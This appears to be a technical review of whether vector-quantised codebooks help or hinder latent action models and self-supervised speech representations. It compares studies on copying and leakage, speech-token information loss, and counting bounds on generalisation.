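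A limit on bits can make a network less likely to copy its target. Suppose a gripper has eight possible positions on a track and moves one step left or right each time. A single real number can represent the next position as easily as the move. A discrete code needs 3 bits to identify the next position but only 1 bit to identify the move, so a small codebook favours encoding the move.

Zhang and colleagues analysed only continuous codes and left quantised ones to future work. Quantised codes probably also favour large changes, since a channel limited in bits also carries the directions of greatest variance first. A codebook would then reduce the network's incentive to copy the static parts of the scene, but the code would still capture the train before the gripper.

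### Results without the codebook

Nikulin and colleagues rebuilt LAPO for simulated cheetah, walker, hopper and humanoid robots, and recorded 5,000 runs for each. One version had clean scenes, while the other had videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes in the robot's colour. To measure how much the codes revealed about the real actions, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the action from the code without affecting how the code is learned.

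Quantisation made the codes much worse even in the clean scenes. Nikulin and colleagues first suspected codebook collapse, and Schmidt and Jiang confirmed to them that LAPO's VQ layer is prone to it and needs extensive tuning. They then tried finite scalar quantisation, which avoids collapse, but even after tuning it brought no significant improvement. Removing quantisation greatly improved the codes in clean scenes but barely improved them in scenes with distractors.

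If the codebook had been the only thing preventing the model from copying, removing it should have made the codes less informative about the actions, but it made them more informative. This contradicts LAPO's ablation, but the two studies recover different kinds of actions. A Procgen player presses one of a short list of buttons, while a simulated robot applies a continuous force at each joint. For a robot with six joints, recording each force to one part in 256 takes 6 × 8 = 48 bits, which is LAPO's entire nominal capacity. Losing capacity to codebook collapse, or using any of the code for something else, then reduces the precision of the recorded forces.

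Nikulin and colleagues then enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 in their own model, LAOM (Latent Action Observation Model). At 32 bits per number, the larger code can hold 262,144 bits, more than twice the storage size of a 64 by 64 frame. This made the codes 2.5 times better at revealing actions in scenes with distractors. Training the inverse model on frames up to ten steps apart doubled their quality again. With two further changes, the total improvement was eightfold.

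These results show that a code with ample room for copying can still contain the action, but not what else it contains. A code that held both the action and most of the next frame could do well on the probe, because the formula doesn't have to use every number in the code. So although Nikulin and colleagues saw no sign of copying, the probe scores alone can't rule out a partial copy.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found that quantisation hindered performance on simulated robots. When they adapted LAPO to the cheetah with shifting colours and camera angles, they therefore replaced finite scalar quantisation with a narrow continuous code of eight numbers.

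### The scene-cut test

Garrido and colleagues compared three ways of limiting a code on a large and varied set of online videos. One model used VQ, one penalised the size of the numbers in the code to make it sparse, and one added noise as in a VAE. All three predicted the features produced by a frozen video encoder instead of pixels. The VQ codebooks had between 16 and 32,768 entries, or 4 to 15 bits per code, and the researchers reset unused entries during training.

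They first measured how well the forward model predicted the next frame when given a code from the inverse model. The sparse and noisy codes ranged from helping little more than no code at all, under a strong penalty, to helping almost as much as an unrestricted code, under a weak one. With VQ codes, the model's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy without a code, even with the larger codebooks. In a clip of a man walking into a room, the sparse and noisy codes reproduced his entrance, while the VQ code produced something closer to a moving blob.

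A low prediction error could be the result of copying, so Garrido and colleagues devised a test for it. They spliced the end of one video onto the beginning of another. Nothing before the cut helps to predict the frame after it, so a model can only predict that frame if the code contains the whole picture. If a model copies frames, its error should not rise at the cut. The table gives the error as LPIPS, which is lower when two images look more alike. "Low" and "high" refer to how much information the code could carry. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models planned short movements of a robot arm.

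| Code | Error in ordinary video | Error at a scene cut | Robot arm's distance from goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, low | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Sparse, high | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Noisy, low | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Noisy, high | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Discrete, low | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Discrete, high | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The error at least doubled in every model, so none encoded the whole next frame. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the variety of the videos makes copying hard to learn, and that the way the code enters the forward model also contributes.

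Unlike the ratios, the absolute errors show that the larger sparse code carried more of the new scene. Its error at a cut was 0.50, compared with 0.66 for the low-capacity sparse code. In pictures decoded from the features, more of the new scene also becomes recognisable as capacity rises, although the quality remains extremely poor. The errors of the two discrete codes differed by only 0.01 at a cut, which fits their small effect in ordinary video. VQ therefore let through the least information, both about the new frame and about everything else.

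This experiment didn't test a code without a size limit. Even the continuous codes had only 128 numbers, while the encoder uses 1,024 numbers to describe a single patch of a frame, so a straightforward copy was impossible with or without VQ. LAPO's unquantised code also had 128 numbers, while a frame has 12,288 colour values. Of the models described so far, only LAOM had a code large enough to hold a raw frame, and Nikulin and colleagues didn't report a scene-cut test.

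The small capacity of VQ did little harm in simple control tasks. With the better discrete code, the robot arm came within 0.14 metres of its goal, compared with 0.15 metres for a model trained on real action labels. Discrete codes also transferred well between videos. Garrido and colleagues inferred a code from one video, applied it to another, inferred it again from the result and applied it back to the original. On videos of people, this raised the error of the better discrete code from 0.27 to 0.29. The error of the high-capacity sparse code rose more, from 0.19 to 0.24, but was still lower than that of the discrete code.

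### The frame-swap test

Lee and colleagues looked for a more limited kind of copying. They tested LAPA (latent action pretraining), a robot learning method whose latent action model uses VQ. They used a collection of real robot recordings and edited copies in which a simulated robot with a different body makes the same movements, so matching frames differed only in the robot's appearance.

The inverse model received the original earlier frame and the edited later frame. The forward model received the original earlier frame and the resulting code. Its output resembled the edited frame, with the other robot in it. If the code had described only the movement, the output would have shown the original robot in its new position.

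Lee and colleagues measured how closely images matched in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. The swap lowered the match to the true next frame by 7.3 decibels compared with ordinary prediction, so the squared error was about five times as large. The match to the edited frame was only 1.9 decibels below what the model achieved when both input frames showed the edited robot. The model generally did 1.4 decibels worse on edited videos, so the output was 4 decibels closer to the edited frame than to the true one.

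They also proved that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable in the linear model. The forward model never receives the later frame, so it can get information about an unpredictable background change only from the code. Omitting this change from the code leads to a larger error than including it, so the best code always includes some of it.

However, the swap test can't distinguish copying the target from accurately describing what changed. In the altered pair, the robot's body changes between the two frames. A code that described every difference would include the new body, even if the model never copied the robot's appearance in ordinary video, where the body stays the same. Garrido and colleagues make a similar point about scene cuts: a model that encodes the new frame when it has no other option might not do so under normal conditions. The swap does show that the codebook didn't restrict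 LAPA's codes to actions.

Lee and colleagues then retrained LAPA's latent action model from scratch with several changes. With action labels, the code must also predict the recorded action. With paired robots, a code inferred from one robot's video must predict the next frame of the other robot's video. Another version uses features from DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, instead of pixels. The last column of the table gives the error of a linear probe for the arm's movement, where 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

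| Training | Match to true next frame (dB) | Match to swapped frame (dB) | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 20.46 | 21.15 | 0.419 |
| With action labels | 22.76 | 18.81 | 0.120 |
| With paired robots | 22.27 | 19.09 | 0.359 |
| With DINOv2 features | 22.56 | 19.20 | 0.315 |

With the prediction loss only, the output was again closer to the swapped frame, but by just 0.69 decibels, compared with 4 in the first test. Over five training runs, the 95% confidence interval was 0.15 to 1.23, so the effect is small but probably real. With any of the three changes, the output was more than 3 decibels closer to the true frame. The architecture and other settings, including the codebook, were the same each time, so the nominal capacity can't explain why only one version leaked the robot's appearance. The difference came from the training signal and the choice of features.

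### How a model can leak without copying

The scene-cut and frame-swap results are compatible, because copying a whole frame takes many bits and leaking one factor takes few. After a cut, the code would have to supply every object in a new scene. After a swap, only the robot differs, and the forward model can take the table, background and camera angle from the earlier frame. If a model has learned to draw eight kinds of robot, 3 bits are enough to identify one. A new kind of robot takes more bits, since the code has to describe its shape and colour, but still far fewer than a complete frame.

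Lee and colleagues' smallest experiment shows that even a very small code can leak information about the target. They used a 4 by 4 pixel grid in which a square moved along a fixed path through the top three rows, while the four pixels in the bottom row switched on or off at random. The model had a codebook of five vectors, so one code could carry at most log2 5, or about 2.3, bits. As the random pixels got brighter, the codes increasingly described them, and the forward model predicted the bottom row better.

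Five codes can't distinguish all 16 patterns of the bottom row, but they can reduce the error by distinguishing some of them. The experiment's design also made the codes more likely to describe this noise. The square followed a fixed path, so the forward model could predict its next move from the earlier frame, which left all 2.3 bits of the code free for the noise. When Lee and colleagues kept the five vectors but added action labels for 1% of the data, or used pairs of grids with different noise, the codes stopped describing the bottom row.

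A codebook small enough to prevent this kind of leak by capacity alone would also be too small to encode most actions. One bit is enough to tell two robots apart, so the code would have to carry less than 1 bit, which is too little to reliably distinguish left from right.

The choice of what to predict may also explain part of the difference between the studies. Garrido and colleagues predicted features from a frozen encoder, and in their clip of the man entering the room, the code didn't capture the exact colour of his shirt. LAPA predicts pixels, where every wrong colour adds to the error. Lee and colleagues' leak disappeared when they switched from pixels to DINOv2 features. The features may contain less of the detail that a pixel loss forces into the code, so a study that uses them is less likely to find leakage, whatever the bottleneck.

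A network with no limit on its code might copy its target, as Schmidt and Jiang expected. Chorowski and colleagues reported copying in speech models without a bottleneck. For video, the evidence supports some limit on the code as a precaution, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be a codebook.

### Replacing the codebook in DiLA

*DiLA*, a latent action model from May 2026, restricts what the inverse model receives as well as what it can send. It divides a frame's features into structure, such as the positions and shapes of objects, and content, such as colours and textures. The inverse model receives only the difference between the structure features of successive frames, so it has no complete later frame to copy. The forward model predicts the new structure, and a separate pathway supplies the content from earlier frames.

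The code is a continuous vector of 256 numbers. Extra terms in the loss keep its norm small and push it towards the opposite vector when the two frames are swapped. The swap requirement suits movement, since the reverse of a step to the left is a step to the right. It would penalise a code that copied frames, because the earlier frame isn't the opposite of the later one.

The developers compared this design with versions that used discrete codes or the noisy codes of a VAE. The discrete version used a codebook of eight vectors with 32 numbers each and a total code length of 512. This gives 16 codes of 3 bits, or 48 bits, the same nominal capacity as LAPO. The table gives the errors after 16 predicted frames, after transferring a code to another video and back, and for a linear probe on four collections of robot data not used in training.

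| Measure (lower is better) | Discrete | Noisy | DiLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted frames | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.263 |
| Transfer and back | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.343 |
| Probe, Franka Kitchen | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Probe, Block Pushing | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| Probe, Push-T | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| Probe, LIBERO Goal | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.119 |

The standard design did best throughout. The discrete and noisy versions were about equally good at predicting and transferring, with differences smaller than the variation between measurements, but the discrete codes were better for recovering the robots' actions on all four collections. By contrast, Garrido and colleagues found that noisy codes beat discrete ones at predicting online videos.

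The developers attribute the weaker results of both alternatives to rigid constraints that distort the natural shape of the action space, but the discrete version may also have had too few bits. They chose its size to give it a capacity comparable to DiLA's, but the two are similar only in the number of dimensions. The discrete code could carry 48 bits, while DiLA's 256 32-bit numbers have a nominal capacity of 8,192 bits. Testing a discrete version with more codes would show whether the loss of precision comes from quantisation itself or from having too few codes.

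## Whether a small code drops irrelevant detail

Speech is a good test of whether a codebook removes irrelevant detail, because a recogniser needs the words but not the speaker's voice or background noise. In an early comparison, discrete codes kept most of the phonemes and lost nearly all information about the speaker, but the decoder received the speaker's identity separately. In models without this separate input, codes keep much of the voice and can lose phonetic detail first. Codebooks have still improved speech recognition, mostly in systems that use them during training and then give the recogniser unquantised vectors.

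### Three bottlenecks on the same speech

Chorowski and colleagues trained autoencoders on audiobook recordings, using a plain narrow layer, a VAE or a VQ-VAE as the bottleneck. By default, each bottleneck passed on 50 vectors per second with 64 numbers each, and the VAE and VQ-VAE had a limit of 14 bits per vector.

To find out what the vectors contained, they trained separate networks, called probes, to predict the phoneme at each moment, the speaker and the speaker's gender. From the encoder's output, before the bottleneck, the probes identified over 70% of phonemes in all the models. After the bottleneck, they identified 50% to 60% with both the plain narrow layer and the VQ codes. With the plain layer, the probes could still predict the speaker well, but with VQ codes they identified almost no speakers and got the gender right about half the time, no better than guessing. The VAE came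 in between, with less accurate phoneme predictions than VQ and more accurate gender predictions.

Most of the speaker information disappeared in the quantisation step. Giving the probe several neighbouring codes improved its phoneme predictions but didn't recover the speaker information. The accuracies are on the probes' training data, which makes the failure to identify speakers more convincing.

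The plain layer could carry far more information than the codes, since 64 numbers at 32 bits each take 2,048 bits. Comparing it with VQ therefore mixes the effect of discreteness with the effect of capacity. The VAE is a fairer comparison because its limit is also measured in bits. Chorowski and colleagues leave open whether VQ beat the VAE because VQ is discrete or because VQ adds no noise.

A second test measured how useful the vectors were by counting how often a program confused snippets of speech that differ only in the middle sound, such as "get" and "got". The table gives the error in percent just before and just after quantisation, with one second of speech from each test speaker.

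| Language | Same speaker, before | Same speaker, after | Different speakers, before | Different speakers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| French | 6.7 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Mandarin | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 11.9 |

When all the snippets come from one speaker, there are no voice differences to remove, and quantisation only loses phonetic detail. Across speakers, the benefit of removing voice differences outweighed that loss in English and French, but only by 0.2 and 0.6 points, and did not outweigh it in Mandarin. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so discarding it loses linguistic information, although the model also had only 2.4 hours of Mandarin to learn from.

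### What the decoder already had

Chorowski and colleagues gave the decoder a speaker label, so the code did not need to carry much information about the voice. The encoder's input features also left out most of the pitch, which removed some information about the voice before encoding.

The label and the input features can explain why VQ removed the voice in particular, but not why it removed more of the voice than the other two bottlenecks, which had the same label and features. When Chorowski and colleagues took the label away, phoneme accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, as one would expect if the codes then had to use some of their bits for the voice. They don't report how well a probe could identify speakers in that version, which would have been the most direct test of the codebook on its own.

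Another of their experiments shows that the decoder's other inputs strongly affect the code. They varied how much of the preceding sound wave the decoder received. With less than about 10 milliseconds, a probe on the signal derived from the codes predicted the speaker's gender with nearly 80% accuracy and phonemes with 55%. With longer stretches, gender accuracy fell to about 60% and phoneme accuracy peaked near 65%. A longer stretch of sound probably reveals more about the voice, so the codes need to carry less of that information.

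### Shrinking the codebook without a speaker label

Chung, Tang and Glass (2020), in *Vector-Quantized Autoregressive Predictive Coding*, directly tested what information a network loses as its codebook shrinks. Their network reads speech one short frame at a time and predicts the frame five steps ahead, without speaker labels. They put a VQ layer after the last of its three main layers and reduced the codebook from 2,048 entries to 64. They then tried to predict the speech sound in each frame and which of 259 people was speaking, using linear classifiers.

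The error in classifying speech sounds was lowest with 512 codes and rose sharply with fewer, while the error in classifying speakers hardly changed. With fewer codes, the network lost phonetic information but retained information about the speaker, the opposite of what a speech recogniser needs. This happened even though Chung and colleagues had normalised the input separately for each speaker, which removes some differences between voices. They caution that the speaker classifier may partly recognise the recording channel, and that the architecture and the prediction task may both contribute to the result.

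Counting bits makes the result less surprising. Identifying one of 259 speakers takes about 8 bits for a whole recording, and the classifier averaged its input over the recording, so each code needed to carry only a little information about the speaker. Speech sounds take more bits because they change about ten times a second and each new one must be encoded. The voice also affects every frame that the network has to predict, so the argument for small codebooks implies that a small code should keep it. That argument assumes that widely shared factors are the useful ones, but the voice, the most widely shared factor here, is irrelevant detail.

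The codebook nevertheless reduced the error in recognizing speech sounds, from 33.3% without it to 30.5% with 128 codes and 28.4% in the best version. The error in recognizing speakers also fell, from 8.5% to 5.5% in the best version, so the improvement can't have come from discarding information about the voice. Chung and colleagues suggest that without a tight limit, the network overfits to fine acoustic detail that doesn't help it predict later frames.

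*A Brief Overview of Unsupervised Neural Speech Representation Learning* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2022) cites this study as evidence that continuous representations consistently beat quantised ones. That is true only within a single trained network, where the vectors entering the VQ layer gave an error of 30.5% and the codes leaving it gave 30.8%. Both errors were lower than that of the network trained without VQ.

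### Limiting the target and limiting the input

The difference between training with a codebook and reading its output matters even more in wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). During pre-training, the model hides about half of the encoded slices of a recording. For each hidden slice, it must pick the true vector from a set of candidates that includes 100 wrong ones from elsewhere in the same recording. Developers then fine-tune the model on transcribed speech. In the standard design, only the candidate vectors go through the quantiser.

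Baevski and colleagues tested all four combinations of continuous and quantised inputs and targets. They shortened the training run and fine-tuned on 10 hours of transcribed speech. The table gives the share of words the recogniser got wrong, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Input to the main network | Target | Word error (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Quantised | 7.97 | 0.02 |
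| Continuous | Continuous | 8.58 | 0.08 |
| Quantised | Continuous | 11.18 | 0.16 |
| Quantised | Quantised | 12.18 | 0.41 |

With continuous inputs, quantising the targets reduced errors by about 7%. Quantising the inputs increased errors by 30% with continuous targets and by 53% with quantised ones. Quantised targets helped only when the inputs were continuous.

When Baevski and colleagues switched from quantised to continuous targets, the model's accuracy on the line-up task rose from 62% to 78%, but it became worse at recognising speech. They explain that continuous targets contain details of the recording, such as speaker and background cues, which make the true vector easier to spot without any knowledge of speech. Suppose a door slams during a hidden vowel, and the slices on either side contain the start and end of the noise. With a continuous target, the model can pick the vector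 that contains a slam. If the vowel gets the same code with or without the slam, the model can't use that clue and has to work out the vowel from the surrounding speech.

Quantising the input permanently removes evidence, while quantising the target changes only what the model has to predict and leaves the whole recording available to the main network. An input quantiser receives about 25 milliseconds of sound and has to reduce it to 16.6 bits before the main network has compared it with its surroundings. A faint hiss might be an "s" or a fault in the microphone, and often only the neighbouring slices can show which. If the code omits the hiss, later layers can't recover it. A mistake in a target does less harm, because it affects one training example among many and the finished recogniser never uses the target.

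This reasoning fits the table, but the ablation doesn't show which details made the task easier. Baevski and colleagues didn't measure how much speaker information the models contained. The speaker is usually the same throughout a recording, so the voice alone can't distinguish the true vector from wrong ones taken from the same recording, though background sounds that come and go could. Vaessen and van Leeuwen point out that taking the wrong vectors from the same recording can make a model ignore the speaker even without a quantiser. When Baevski and colleagues took half of the wrong vectors from other recordings, the word error rose from 7.97% to 8.79%.

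The advantage of quantised targets also depends on the details of the quantiser. Four codebooks of 18 entries allow 16.7 bits, almost the same as the standard quantiser, but gave a word error of 9.02%, worse than continuous targets. Removing the standard quantiser's penalty for uneven use of the codes raised the error to 8.48%, which cancelled most of the benefit. Nominal capacity therefore can't explain the advantage.

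### Codes for recording conditions

A quantised target removes nuisance detail only if the codes represent something else. Ling and Liu (2020), in *DECOAR 2.0*, warn that a line-up task doesn't guarantee this. In noisy data, a model could use its codes for acoustic conditions, such as whether someone is speaking or how loud the background is, because these vary within a recording and so help it pick out the right vector. Ling and Liu present this as a risk and don't measure it.

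Ling and Liu's model, DeCoAR 2.0, reconstructs the hidden frames instead of picking the correct one from a set of candidates. A quantiser the same size as the one in wav2vec 2.0 sits between the encoder and the reconstruction layers. After pre-training, they remove the quantiser and train a recogniser on the encoder's continuous output. With 10 hours of transcribed speech, pre-training with the quantiser lowered the word error rate from 6.29% to 5.43% on clear recordings and from 18.54% to 13.27% on harder ones.

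Ling and Liu suspect that the quantiser makes the encoder keep more information about speech sounds and less about the speaker and the recording conditions. The larger gain on difficult recordings fits this. But adding a codebook to the network of Chung and colleagues improved recognition and also made speakers easier to identify, so better recognition doesn't prove that speaker information has been removed. Their loss also differs from the one that Ling and Liu criticise, and the comparison doesn't test whether training the model to pick the correct target from several candidates would have filled the codebook with information about recording conditions.

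### Discrete and continuous targets since wav2vec 2.0

Later models kept discrete targets but dropped the quantiser inside the network. HuBERT, from 2021, groups short stretches of speech into clusters before training, then learns to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch. Borgholt and colleagues note that fixed clusters make training more stable, because the targets don't change abruptly. They also think quantised targets make sense because quantising discards brief noise, which carries little information about a phoneme that lasts a tenth of a second on average.

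data2vec, by contrast, has continuous targets. As Vaessen and van Leeuwen describe it, a second copy of the network supplies them, with weights that are a running average of the first copy's. Speech models can therefore learn by predicting hidden content without a codebook anywhere, although the type of target affects what they learn.

*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2025) compared four such models by clustering their output into 100, 500 or 2,000 codes. Codes from models with discrete targets, such as HuBERT, captured linguistic content even with few clusters, while those from data2vec and a related model did so only with many. The models differed mainly near their last layers, and their middle layers behaved much alike. Discrete targets thus seem to make the last layers group speech by its sounds, so that a small codebook added later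 mostly separates those sounds.

### What speech tokens keep and lose today

Many current systems cluster the output of a speech model such as HuBERT or WavLM and pass the cluster codes to a language model as tokens. The tokens can't contain more information than the continuous vectors they come from, but they can make some of that information easier to use.

*Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a large benchmark, measures the losses. It compares continuous WavLM vectors with WavLM tokens from two codebooks of 1,000 entries each, which carry at most about 1,000 bits per second. It also tests EnCodec, a system that learned its codes by reconstructing audio, at 1,500 bits per second. The table gives some of the results.

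| Measure (%) | Continuous WavLM | WavLM tokens | EnCodec tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error, clear speech | 4.1 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Word error, difficult speech | 6.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Accuracy, speaker's intent | 86.1 | 76.3 | 42.9 |
| Accuracy, emotion | 63.1 | 61.5 | 45.5 |
| Accuracy, speaker's identity | 99.7 | 76.6 | 89.8 |
| Error, same speaker or not | 2.1 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

The WavLM tokens lost far more information about the voice than about the words. When a classifier had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, its error rose tenfold, but a different classifier still named the right speaker three times out of four. This partial loss helps to reconcile two claims in recent papers. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) cites earlier work showing that quantisation can remove speaker information,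 while Onda and colleagues cite work showing that plenty of it remains accessible in the tokens.

Tokens with a similar capacity can lose quite different information. EnCodec's tokens allow more bits than WavLM's, and they preserve the speaker better but the words much worse. EnCodec is trained to reproduce the sound, which requires keeping the voice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the WavLM tokeniser also has over 20 times as many parameters.

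In the same benchmark, replacing continuous vectors with WavLM tokens increased errors more on the two smaller training sets. On clear English speech, with 960 hours of training data, the recogniser made 17% more errors with tokens. With 116 hours of Basque it made 54% more, and with 8 hours of Welsh 41% more. If tokens helped by removing distractions, they should help most when there is little data from which to learn what to ignore. The change of language may account for part of the larger increase in errors.

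The benchmark also contains some evidence that leaving out detail helps. The word error on clear speech was 12.7% with 2 EnCodec codebooks and 8.4% with 8. With 32, it rose to 10.0%, even though the reconstructed sound was closer to the original than with 8. *Discrete Audio Tokens* attributes this rise to redundant codes and the complexity they add for the recogniser.

### Phonemes, emotion and noise

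In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison inside language models. They clustered the last-layer outputs of HuBERT or WavLM into 2,000 codes, merged repeated codes, and combined frequent sequences into longer tokens. The codes carry at most about 550 bits per second, while the continuous vectors occupy 819,200. The table shows the results for WavLM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

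| Measure (%) | Continuous | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Word error, clear speech | 1.65 | 2.96 |
| Word error, noisy places | 5.43 | 9.13 |
| Phoneme error | 10.44 | 7.02 |
| Accuracy, speaker's intent | 85.57 | 66.96 |
| Accuracy, emotion | 65.87 | 36.12 |

Tokens did better than the continuous version only on phonemes, though this held for both speech models and both language models in the study. Wang and colleagues think the codes line up with phonemes, which makes phonemes easier to learn. This is the best recent evidence that dropping detail helps, but the set-up may also have favoured the tokens. The continuous version joined every two neighbouring vectors into one, which could blur short sounds. Tokens also did worse on word recognition, which they should have improved if they were simply a better record of speech sounds.

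Using tokens lowered emotion-recognition scores by 30 percentage points in Wang and colleagues' study but by less than 2 in *Discrete Audio Tokens*, on the same collection of recordings. Wang and colleagues used one codebook and merged repeated codes, which removes information about timing, while *Discrete Audio Tokens* used two codebooks and a classifier built for the task. The large loss therefore isn't inherent in discrete codes.

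Emotion is another detail that can be a nuisance for one use and essential for another. Onda and colleagues changed the pitch and loudness of recordings and counted how many tokens changed. With the same underlying model, clustering emotional speech instead of neutral audiobooks made the codes more sensitive to these changes. Averaging neighbouring vectors before clustering could make the codes more sensitive to pitch and loudness and less sensitive to the speaker. Developers can therefore influence what the codes keep without changing the number of codes.

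Background noise is irrelevant to almost every use, but tokens don't reliably remove it. With HuBERT and a smaller language model, tokens did slightly better than continuous vectors on clear audiobooks, with a word error rate of 4.56% against 4.91%. Wang and colleagues then took recognisers trained only on audiobooks and tested them on recordings from buses, cafés and streets, where the word error rate was 20.35% with tokens and 10.81% with continuous vectors. When noise is strong enough to change the code, the language model receives a different symbol and no information that the original was nearly as close a match.

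### Recovering the lost detail

One remedy is to use more codes per vector. In *Bridging the Gap between Continuous and Informative Discrete Representations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use multi-head quantisation, which splits each speech vector into segments and gives each segment its own code. They also try randomly chosen sets of the vector's numbers in place of segments. They report results close to those of continuous vectors, and in some cases better. This suggests that a single codebook drops some relevant detail, which the additional codes recover.

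*Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* (2026) keeps the single codebook but uses it differently after training. The recogniser trains on ordinary tokens, which saves storage and time. At inference, the system replaces each token with a probability for each code, based on how close the vector is to each cluster, so a sound halfway between two clusters counts as partly one and partly the other. This gave better recognition than continuous vectors on speech by non-native speakers, whose sounds may often fall between the usual categories. Training on discrete codes may have helped the recogniser, but probabilities are real numbers, so its input at inference was no longer limited to log2 K bits.

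## Whether fewer bits guarantee better generalisation

A code with few bits guarantees good generalisation only if the encoder did not learn from the examples that train the decoder. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of bits grows, because it depends on the number of possible codes. If the encoder learns from the same examples, even a model with a one-bit code can get perfect results in training and do no better than chance on new data.

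### Counting the possible classifiers

Suppose a fixed encoder assigns each input one of K codes, and training only determines which label the decoder gives for each code. Each code can get any of |Y| labels, so there are |Y|^K possible classifiers, however large the decoder is.

Take one of these classifiers, picked before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is its average error on n independent examples, and its test error is the average it would have on unlimited new examples from the same source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Training picks a classifier after seeing the examples, however, so the bound has to cover all the classifiers at once. The chance that any of them exceeds t is at most |Y|^K × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives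 a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error − training error ≤ √((K ln|Y| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With two labels, 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and K = 1,024, the numerator is 710 + 3 = 713, so the gap is at most √(713/200,000), or about 0.06. The table gives the bound for other codebook sizes.

| Bits per code | K | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.011 |
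| 10 | 1,024 | 0.060 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.91 |

The gap can never exceed 1, so the bound for a 20-bit code gives no information. Each extra bit doubles K, which roughly doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.06 with a 20-bit code would take about 102 million examples.

The guarantee is weak for large codes, and models that use them can in fact generalise badly. Suppose all 2²⁰ codes are equally common and a coin flip decided the label of each one. A training set of 100,000 examples contains only about 9% of the codes. The decoder can learn the correct labels for those codes and make no training errors, but it has to guess the labels for the rest, so it gets about 45% of new inputs wrong.

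A small gap between training and test error doesn't mean that either error is small. With only 16 codes for 1,000 equally common classes, a decoder is nearly always wrong, both in training and on new data. In *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, Vuong (2025) proves that the lowest achievable loss never increases as the codebook grows, but the number of examples needed for a given generalisation guarantee rises. A larger K can therefore lower the achievable error, but it also increases the risk of overfitting.

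### Why low entropy is not enough

The counting bound depends on K, the number of available codes, but a network may use some codes very rarely, so one might hope to replace K with 2^H, where H is the entropy of the codes. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, trace this idea to Naftali Tishby, who argued that an input with entropy H effectively takes only 2^H values.

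The argument fails because entropy is an average. Suppose an input takes one common value 99% of the time and otherwise one of about 2⁹² equally rare values. Its entropy is only 1 bit. A classifier can easily learn the label of the common value, but it has to guess the labels of rare values it hasn't seen. If each rare value's label was set by a coin flip, getting the error well below 0.5% would take an astronomical number of examples.

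Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a guarantee based on entropy, but it needs about 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples to keep the generalisation gap within ε. With H = 2 bits and ε = 0.1, that is more than 2¹²⁰ examples. A codebook of four vectors also limits entropy to 2 bits, but the counting bound guarantees the same gap with 289 examples at δ = 0.05. The stronger guarantee therefore comes mainly from the hard limit on the number of codes. Low entropy measured after training is much weaker evidence of good generalisation, even when the encoder is fixed.

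### An encoder that memorises the labels

The counting bound does not hold when the encoder learns from the same examples as the decoder. Suppose the encoder stores every training input whose label is 1. It outputs 1 for a stored input and 0 for anything else, and the decoder uses that bit as the predicted label. The training error is zero. If the two labels are equally common and new inputs practically never repeat old ones, the encoder outputs 0 for every new input, and the test error is 50%.

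This can happen with any number of examples. For K = 2 and n = 100,000, the counting bound would allow a gap of only 0.005, but it doesn't apply here because its proof assumes the encoder was chosen before anyone saw the labels. Measuring the information in the code doesn't reveal the problem either. The code is constant on new inputs, so it carries no information about them and looks perfectly compressed.

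Adding noise or requiring a smooth encoder doesn't necessarily make a code with little information generalise well. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) describes a noisy code whose information about new inputs tends to zero while the test error stays at one half. A smooth encoder can do the same if it is allowed to change steeply, because it can store the labels in narrow bumps around the training inputs.

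A valid bound therefore has to include the complexity of the encoder. If training can choose among F encoders, there are at most F × |Y|^K combinations of encoder and decoder, and the counting argument gives

test error − training error ≤ √((ln F + K ln|Y| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

An encoder with one million parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so ln F can be about 22 million. With 100,000 examples, the bound is then 10.5, which is uninformative. A codebook of 1,024 vectors adds only 710 to those 22 million, so reducing it to two vectors would hardly change the bound. Networks often generalise much better than such a count suggests, but the count can't show that the codebook is the reason.

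Vuong's bound also includes the number of possible encoders. For a loss between 0 and 1, it limits one part of the gap, the part due to assigning inputs to the wrong codes, to

K √((ln(1/δ) + ln F + 1) / n)

In this bound, K is outside the square root, so doubling the codebook size quadruples the number of examples required. With K = 1,024 and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 6.5 even if there is only one possible encoder, whereas the simple counting bound is 0.06.

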